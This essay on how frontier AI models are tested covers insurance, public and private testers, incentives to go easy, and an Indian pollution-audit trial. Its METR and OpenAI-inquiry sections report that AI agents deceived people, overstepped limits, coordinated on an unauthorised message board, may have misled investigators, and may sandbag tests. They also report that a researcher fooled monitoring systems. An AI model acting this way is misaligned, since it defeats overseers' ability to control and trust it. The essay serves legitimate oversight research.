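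Rare catastrophes are especially hard to price. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. If the annual chance of one is 1 in 1,000, the insurer should expect to lose an average of $100 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100, it should expect to lose $1 billion. Ten years of experience would barely help the insurer decide which estimate was right, because the chance of seeing no disaster in that time is about 99% in the first case and 90% in the second. Car insurers can learn from frequent accidents, but AI insurers would have to rely on model tests and expert judgement, the same evidence that regulators find difficult to assess.

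The losses could also be larger than any insurer can pay. An insurer would normally limit its cover. If a policy paid at most $5 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount in a $500 billion disaster as in a $5 billion one. It would have a strong reason to prevent the smaller disaster, but no extra financial reason to stop it from growing. Koivula and Tlaie see a role for insurers in rewarding good assessments, but warn that the global, systemic nature of AI risk makes this role difficult and that it would require robust liability laws.

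AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more of the money from financial markets, through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a regular return, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the losses. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover, as they require liability cover for nuclear facilities and offshore drilling. The bonds would spread the loss among many investors and set the money aside in advance. But investors would still have to estimate the chance of an event with almost no history, and the bonds could pay out no more than investors had put in.

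Trout (2024) proposes a government programme, without private insurers, to cover AI disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join, and the programme would charge each of them according to its risk. Trout prefers this to having the government back up private insurers because it would let officials influence developers' incentives directly. No government could pay compensation after a catastrophe that destroyed it along with everyone else. For lesser disasters, the government would bear the loss and so would have the same reason as an insurer to examine developers itself.

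## The case for public testing and against reliance on private testers

Insurance pays for harm after it has happened. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues that insurance can't work for a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate, and that a public authority would have to evaluate frontier models beforehand and have the legal power to stop them. On this view, a public body, or at least one central body answerable to the public, should do any testing that the law requires.

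Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. He drew a parallel with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children working in mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate. Its four inspectors were far too few for thousands of mills, and public AI testers have also been understaffed.

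### Why a market might reward weak testing

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl criticizes the licensed markets proposed by Fathom and by Hadfield and Clark. Scholl argues that developers want their certificates quickly and cheaply, so a tester that goes beyond the government's minimum standard loses work to one that doesn't, because the extra testing takes longer and costs more. Testers therefore have no commercial reason to look for dangers that the standard missed.

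Customers may not correct this, since they wouldn't suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Scholl argues that some might even prefer a developer with a lenient tester, because they would expect the developer to focus more on useful features.

The threat of losing a licence may do little to keep private testers strict. A credit rating agency that was strict before 2008 could lose a bank's business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten the agency's survival. Penalties for accountants have sometimes been small too. Scholl cites a fine of $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. Arthur Andersen did lose its customers after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

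Scholl objects to random assignment because it would remove the competition that is supposed to make testers improve their methods. This is his least convincing point, since testers could compete for something other than customers, such as high ratings from officials in Anthropic's version. But the officials would have to recognise a better test, which again requires expertise inside government.

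Scholl does not propose a public tester, and one of his arguments against private testers also applies to public ones. Fathom's Andrew Freedman wrote that independent testers could keep the facts about AI separate from political choices. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not protected them from politics. A government laboratory would be at least as exposed to politics as a private tester.

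### Tests that nobody has to act on

Even an excellent test may change nothing if the developer can ignore the result. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, points out that Apollo Research's plan for reducing risk assumed laws requiring independent audits and laws requiring action after a worrying result. The essay claims that neither kind of law existed, and that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

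The essay also objects that this kind of testing puts the burden of proof on outsiders. Development continues unless they show that a particular model is dangerous, but the essay argues that companies should have to show that their research won't cause a catastrophe. Evaluators can't provide that proof, because a test that finds no danger doesn't prove that a model is safe. The UK institute has said that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe".

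The most contested claim is that evaluations draw money and effort away from passing binding laws. Readers who replied to the essay pointed to existing laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and one said that evaluators' work had often helped pass such laws. Another argued that legislators find it easier to require testing when competent testers already exist. The claim about diverted money and effort is much weaker than the essay's argument about consequences, because the essay doesn't show that the people and donations now supporting evaluations would otherwise have gone to lobbying, and many evaluators are engineers who might have joined a developer instead.

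The claim that no government had acted became partly outdated in the summer of 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI was only peripherally involved. It seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its findings had little apparent influence on a decision that presidential advisers and business leaders were fighting over. The United States therefore had a public tester and a government willing to restrict models, but no rule linking restrictions to the tester's findings.

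Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that compulsory assessments encourage minimum compliance, which applies to public testers as much as to private ones. It would help somewhat if the developer had to convince the inspector before it could release the model.

### What a public tester can do that a private one can't

Some tests require classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge. CAISI said in May 2026 that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments and that experts from across government take part. Developers frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can measure what a model can do if an attacker gets past the safeguards. A private firm could hire people with security clearances, but the government would still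 decide what classified information they could see.

A legislature can give a public inspector the right to enter a developer's premises, demand records and test a model without the developer's consent, as EU law partly does for the European AI Office. It could give private testers a right of access too, as California's agency proposes, but legislators may hesitate to give one private company the power to compel another.

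A public tester can lose a developer's goodwill without going out of business. In November 2026 the UK institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that existing safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A commercial tester would find it awkward to write that about all its clients. But public testing replaces some dependence on developers with dependence on ministers, and the letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it.

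### The record of CAISI and the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is by far the larger of the two. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. It tests models before and after release, and researches safeguards and ways to control models that misbehave. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

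CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. It estimates that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million.

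The UK institute's larger budget seems to have helped it find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer reports that the safety information published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. This evidence is imperfect, since CAISI may have found problems that it could report only in secret.

Neither institute can compel a developer to take part. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes Burnham asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. If the institute needs an invitation from developers, it has some of METR's reasons to stay on good terms with them. The ControlAI adviser reports hearing from insiders at evaluation organisations that they would lose access to models if they voiced criticism publicly. Emma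 Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) makes a similar complaint about CAISI, which calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government.

Testing may also fail to keep a harmful product off the market if the tester cannot block its release. The MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the UK institute's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The minister replied that existing law already made some of those images illegal. That law lets the state punish people after the harm that pre-release testing is meant to prevent.

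The damage from political control is most visible in the United States. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the closer connection might bring it more money and attention. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing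 frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

METR published its evaluations during the same months. Public ownership therefore doesn't guarantee that the public learns anything. A law could help by requiring publication, with exceptions for dangerous details, and by giving the head of the public testing body a fixed term.

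Governments struggle to recruit AI experts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". The UK institute has managed to hire such people, including former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who are now among its senior staff. Their careers give them expertise, but also give the ControlAI adviser grounds to doubt the institute's independence. Government reorganisations also take time. When Burnham's new government broke up the institute's parent department in July, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said such a change would take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported.

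### Hassabis's mixed body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body for frontier AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes it as "a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation". His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

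The body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models, and update them as models improve. Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security, and look for cyber and biological dangers and signs of deception. Once its methods had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass its tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

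This would answer two of the objections to a private market, because developers couldn't shop for a tester and a failed test would eventually keep a model off the market. But the voluntary phase could last a long time, because Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the methods were good enough. He also expects developers to help design the early tests. Later the body would write "held-out" tests, which developers can't see in advance and so can't train their models to pass.

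Most of the money would probably come from industry, which Hassabis thinks necessary to pay for top staff and computing power. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, and Fortune (2026) presumes that the developers would also have seats. A handful of companies might then fund the body and help govern it. FINRA doesn't depend on so few payers, because it regulates thousands of firms. Fortune also cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the AI body, and notes that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations. The SEC would have to acquire expertise in frontier AI to notice weak tests.

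Martin Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised Hassabis's idea for an AI standards body. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. In early December, the signatories of the White House Accord were instead preparing to hire their own auditors.

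### One body or several

The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want a single body to set standards and certify compliance, though they disagree on how much power Washington should have. One body could run the same tests on every developer's models and compare the results. It would also bring scarce experts together. But if its tests missed a problem, or a president told it not to disclose one, nobody else would be in a position to report it.

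Using several testers can be much safer than using one, or much less safe, depending mostly on who decides which tester's verdict counts. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of missing a particular dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated. If three testers must all approve the model, the chance that the flaw gets through is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the developer needs only one approval and can try each of the three in turn, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

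Real testers would do worse than the 3% figure because they share methods and often recruit from the same companies. Requiring every tester's approval would also hold back more safe models. If three testers each wrongly failed 10% of safe models, again independently, together they would hold back about 27%. Three full examinations would need three teams, and there are barely enough specialists for one.

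Some plans divide the work between public and private testers. Hassabis's body would draw on outside auditors, and a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and supervise private testers. CAISI already uses outside help. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A public body that makes the final decision can leave some specialist work to outsiders, but it needs enough specialists of its own to reject poor work.

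Hatheway would spread the work more widely, across research institutes at universities and non-profits that publish their methods and results. Governments and philanthropists would fund them. An order like the one that stopped CAISI from publishing wouldn't bind these institutes, although a hostile government could still cut its share of their funding. Public testers in different countries offer similar protection, since no single government can stop them all from publishing.

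## Whether outside testers can build enough expertise

Whoever pays them, outside testers start out knowing much less about a model than the developer's own staff, who trained it and can look up how they did it. The developers also have more people. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The first three companies said the estimate was too low but gave no figures of their own. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees in total when its head, Elizabeth Barnes, spoke to Business Insider.

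Outside testers can make up for some of this by gaining experience with models from several developers. Safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI rarely get to inspect each other's unreleased models, but an outside tester may work with both companies.

### What a tester gains from several clients

The simplest gain from sharing a tester is lower cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a test suite costs $10 million to build and $1 million to run for each client. A tester with one client has to charge it $11 million to break even. With five clients, the total cost is $15 million, or $3 million each. If the five developers instead hired separate testers, and each tester built its own suite, the developers would pay $55 million in total.

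Some tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hundred flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million, not including the work of writing the tests.

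A tester can also take what it learns at one developer to the next. In March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October it published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Someone who knows how one company's monitors fail has a better idea of what to try on another's, though two exercises are too few to measure how much this helps. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five developers, including Amazon, so its staff have probably examined unreleased models from more companies than most developers' employees have.

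Results from a single tester should also be easier to compare, because it can score every model in the same way. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Two testers using different scoring rules could have run the same tasks on the same model and published results that differed by a factor of more than 20. But consistent scoring helps only if the tasks are hard enough, and METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure.

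### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the main trial of outside testing across several developers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had proposed assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results into public assessments of the industry. Most risk assessments cover a single model when the developer releases it, so they can miss the danger from models that a company uses internally, sometimes well before customers see them.

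METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how staff used the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes three strands of work.

- Capabilities. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also asked the companies what work they gave their agents.
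- Willingness to cause harm. METR collected incidents from public documents, from private reports by the companies and from cheating in its own tests. It rated each one on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and on how hard it tried to hide this.
- Safeguards. METR gathered information about the companies' monitoring and drew on its researcher's weeks inside Anthropic.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits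 to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The researcher at Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once. The models METR studied needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read that reasoning in the same way. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

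The report gave METR a common way to describe incidents at different companies, but a fair ranking would be difficult. A company that watches its agents closely and reports problems candidly will supply more incidents than one that does neither. METR's access also varied. It spent weeks attacking monitors from the inside at Anthropic, and the matching exercise at OpenAI came months later. METR's main conclusions therefore describe the four companies as a group. A regulator can learn something from them about the industry's risk, but not which company is most dangerous.

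METR relied partly on what the companies told it, including that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If that were wrong, the written reasoning would be worse evidence of what a model was doing. METR gave little weight to tests that try to provoke misbehaviour in artificial settings, and it found that the monitoring systems varied in quality. It also expected its reassuring findings to be out of date within months, as larger and more durable rogue deployments became substantially more plausible.

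Even so, the project is good evidence that working across companies can teach testers things that single-model tests don't. METR says its broad analysis and deep access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. That is METR's assessment of its own work, but the four companies did let one small organisation examine their internal models in the same period, and METR thinks it could do this regularly.

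### Why the gains may be smaller than they look

A tester that promises to keep one developer's secrets can't share them with another. Its staff will remember what they saw, but they may be unable to write it down for colleagues, publish it or explain to the next client why they want to try a particular attack. Holding several companies' secrets also makes a tester more attractive to thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

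Developers also differ in the access they give testers. If one lets a tester inspect its training data and another only lets it send questions to the finished model, the tester can't run the same examination at both. Time can also be short. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for testers, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Some testers also told Axios that they share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Testers working under these limits will tend to run the tests they already have, because they have no time to design new ones for the model.

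Those tests go out of date quickly. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores barely distinguish them. Methods can also fail because people change how they use AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure AI's effect by timing each task. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

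Reusing a test can also spoil it. When a tester runs its questions through a developer's systems, the developer may be able to see them and train the next model on the answers. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that this could be why every model scores 95% on a benchmark. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a solution that AVERI and Google have tried. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) went into a sealed computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run, Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. This setup would let a tester use the same questions at several companies. In this trial, though, AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a safety score, so outsiders had nothing to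 compare.

The cost example gives a sense of how much these problems matter.

| Situation | Calculation | Cost per client |
|---|---|---|
| One client | $10m + $1m | $11m |
| Five clients share a suite | $10m ÷ 5 + $1m | $3m |
| Five clients, but the tester rebuilds 40% of the suite for each | $6m ÷ 5 + $4m + $1m | $6.2m |
| The suite goes out of date after two clients | $10m ÷ 2 + $1m | $6m |
| Two testers with separate suites each examine all five clients | 2 × ($10m ÷ 5 + $1m) | $6m |

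Either rebuilding part of the suite or losing it early roughly doubles the price, but sharing is still cheaper than having a separate suite. If both happen, with 40% rebuilt for each client and only two clients served, each client pays $8 million and loses most of the saving.

The last row is the price of a second tester, in case the first has a blind spot that would affect all five developers. Developers might also learn what a single tester looks for and adjust their models to pass. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Two test suites built around similar settings could therefore easily miss the same problem.

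### The 2026 inquiry at OpenAI

The outside investigators of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident were skilled but had very little time. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, Mother Jones reports. The three of them therefore put in at most 18 working days.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work to examine, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026) estimates in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the records alone contained as much text as 10,000 typical novels. To read them all, each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day. They used AI systems for most of the reading, which used up the $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

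The AI systems were poor investigators. Some took on the point of view of the agents they were investigating and described their conduct too charitably. One AI analyst suggested that another had overstated its concern about an agent, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the misbehaving agents talked to one another. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote that the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. According to The Next Web, the human investigators also couldn't rule out that the model they were using, a version of which had taken part in the incident, had deliberately misled them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the field for using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

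The team's use of AI was reasonable, because without it the team could have read only a tiny sample. But the credits couldn't provide the judgement needed to check what the AI produced. More time with the evidence would have helped, and OpenAI has since allowed more in at least one case. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, under the November agreements, Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. That is about 500 person-days, though Apollo has a broader job that covers training, safety tests and internal use.

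### Budgets and staff

Testers have much more money than they used to. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is almost five times Transformer's estimate of CAISI's yearly funding, though METR may spend it over several years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant received in October. Epoch AI is a research non-profit that built one of the Frontier Risk Report's benchmarks with METR.

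Investors have begun to fund testing too. Inc. Russia reports that Vals AI, founded in 2024, raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its revenue has grown eightfold compared with 2025, and its staff grew from 8 to 25 in less than a year, with plans to hire another 10 to 15. Vals charges developers for tests and keeps its questions secret. It tests for cyber and biological risks, but customers also use its scores on professional tasks to choose between models, so only part of its growth is in safety testing.

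AVERI is smaller. When it launched in January, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, according to The Decoder. It mainly studies and promotes auditing, so its budget adds few people who are available to test models.

Testing organisations have more trouble finding people than money. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Barnes said that METR, which was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000, was short of talent, not funds. METR now lists 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. One of the 25 is Greenblatt, whose move from another non-profit strengthens METR but doesn't add anyone to the field.

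Developers recruit from the same small group. Hashim reported in June that Dean Ball, who wrote the plan for voluntary private certification, was joining OpenAI, and that several academics who study AI had gone to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Hashim suspects that the chance to see the technology from the inside may attract them even more than the pay. Testers who work inside developers can now offer recruits a little of that access. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the AI companies already.

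### Accountants and evaluators

The large accounting firms could supply more testers quickly. They have thousands of staff and long experience of signing opinions that others rely on. Suppose a developer's safety framework says that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release. An accountant can check that the test took place, that staff ran it on the right version of the model and that the right person approved the release. But a developer could pass these checks with a useless test, because it takes an evaluator to tell whether the questions were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability, or whether the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

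James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and so have a stake in the matter, compare the two professions in a Korea Times opinion article. They expect accounting firms to be able to hire technical staff, but to have more trouble fitting those people's knowledge into a method that meets auditing standards, which Illinois will require from 2028. They say a mature profession needs measurable criteria and records that let another professional reproduce the work. Evaluation is still far from having these, as the two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. Good evaluators also improvise when a model does something unexpected, which is difficult to write into a standard procedure.

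Evaluation organisations have the opposite problem, since they mostly do research and testing, not formal compliance checks. The Malackowskis add that many of these organisations have research relationships with the developers they would examine.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills could subcontract or form consortia, covering evaluation, safety, security and governance between them. Evaluators are scarce, and this would let accountants take over the work that doesn't need an evaluator. But the firm that signs the opinion would have to stand behind technical work it might not be able to judge. In September, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, for what NPR describes as the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, with access like an employee's. Accenture will need people who can use that access to find problems that Anthropic's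 own specialists have missed.

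## Whether payment by the tested firm changes the findings

A tester skilled enough to find a problem still has to report it, and an honest report may cost the tester money if the developer is paying. The tester can avoid that loss without inventing results, by choosing an easier test, accepting the developer's explanation of an odd result or moving a worrying finding from the summary to an appendix.

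### Why a paid tester might go easy

The fee for the current test gives the tester a fairly weak incentive to report favorable findings, especially if the developer has already paid it. But the tester also wants next year's fee, and the developer can hire another tester. The developer may also buy other services, such as consulting or extra staff, which can be worth more than the test. A tester that passes a dangerous model may never face consequences, or may pay a small fine years later.

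A simple model puts these together. A tester that cares only about money will lean towards a false pass when:

(chance of losing the client after a bad report) × (value of the client) > (chance of detection) × (penalty)

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 30% chance of leaving its tester after a bad report, that its future business is worth $8 million to the tester, and that outsiders would detect a false pass 5% of the time. An honest bad report would then cost the tester an average of $2.4 million (30% × $8 million). The penalty for a detected false pass would have to exceed $48 million ($2.4 million ÷ 5%) to outweigh that loss. The $745,000 fine for FTX's accountants, which Scholl cites, would be too small even if detection were certain.

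The penalty can include lost business as well as fines. If the tester had five clients of this size and exposure drove them all away, it would lose $40 million, which is still less than the penalty needed. That amount grows with delay, to about $94 million if the penalty arrives ten years later and the tester discounts future money at 7% a year.

The calculation changes a great deal when someone else assigns the tester, because the developer can no longer drop it after a bad report.

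| Arrangement | Average cost of an honest report | Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the tester | $2.4m | 5% | $48m |
| Developer chooses, with back-checks | $2.4m | 20% | $12m |
| Someone else assigns the tester, but the developer might buy $2m of other services from it | 30% × $2m = $0.6m | 5% | $12m |
| The same, with back-checks | $0.6m | 20% | $3m |
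| Someone else assigns the tester, and it can sell the developer nothing else | $0 | 5% | $0 |

An assigned tester on a fixed fee, as in the last row, can still save money by doing less work. If a thorough test costs $1 million more than a superficial one, and there is a 5% chance that anyone notices the difference, the penalty for skimping has to exceed $20 million to deter it. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the work, help against both leniency and laziness.

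How a fund pays its testers matters too. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose paying them for milestones, such as finishing data collection or delivering evidence that others can inspect. They rule out payment that depends on a favourable result, and they rule out extra pay for finding more failures because it would give testers a reason to exaggerate.

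### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on this question comes from environmental audits of factories. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid themselves. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for filing inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, auditors often did not take all the measurements.

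Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and kept the rest under the old rules as a control group. The new rules made four changes.

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
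- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

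Towards the end of the trial, the colleges back-checked a sample of control plants so the researchers could see how honestly auditors reported under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors in the control group reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

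Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, auditors still reported readings in the band just below the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement in reporting didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The new incentives would also have made little difference if the whole problem were that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial, an argument from psychology that Duflo and colleagues cite.

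Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

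The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They did so because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately, and because the changes depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses its auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If officials assign auditors but nobody checks their work, an auditor can keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a side payment from the plant. If someone back-checks the work but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win clients.

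Two non-randomised comparisons give some evidence about the separate effects. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after a recent back-check of one of their clients there, even though those plants still chose and paid them. This suggests that checking helps even when the client pays. The trial doesn't show what would happen if only payment changed.

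Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Yet in every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. Kalkar and colleagues describe a partial exception in British finance, where the regulator can order a review of a firm by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way.

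### Credit ratings and the value of a good name

Bond ratings provide a clearer test of whether payment itself changes the findings. A rating agency judges how likely the issuer of a bond, usually a company or government, is to repay it. Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

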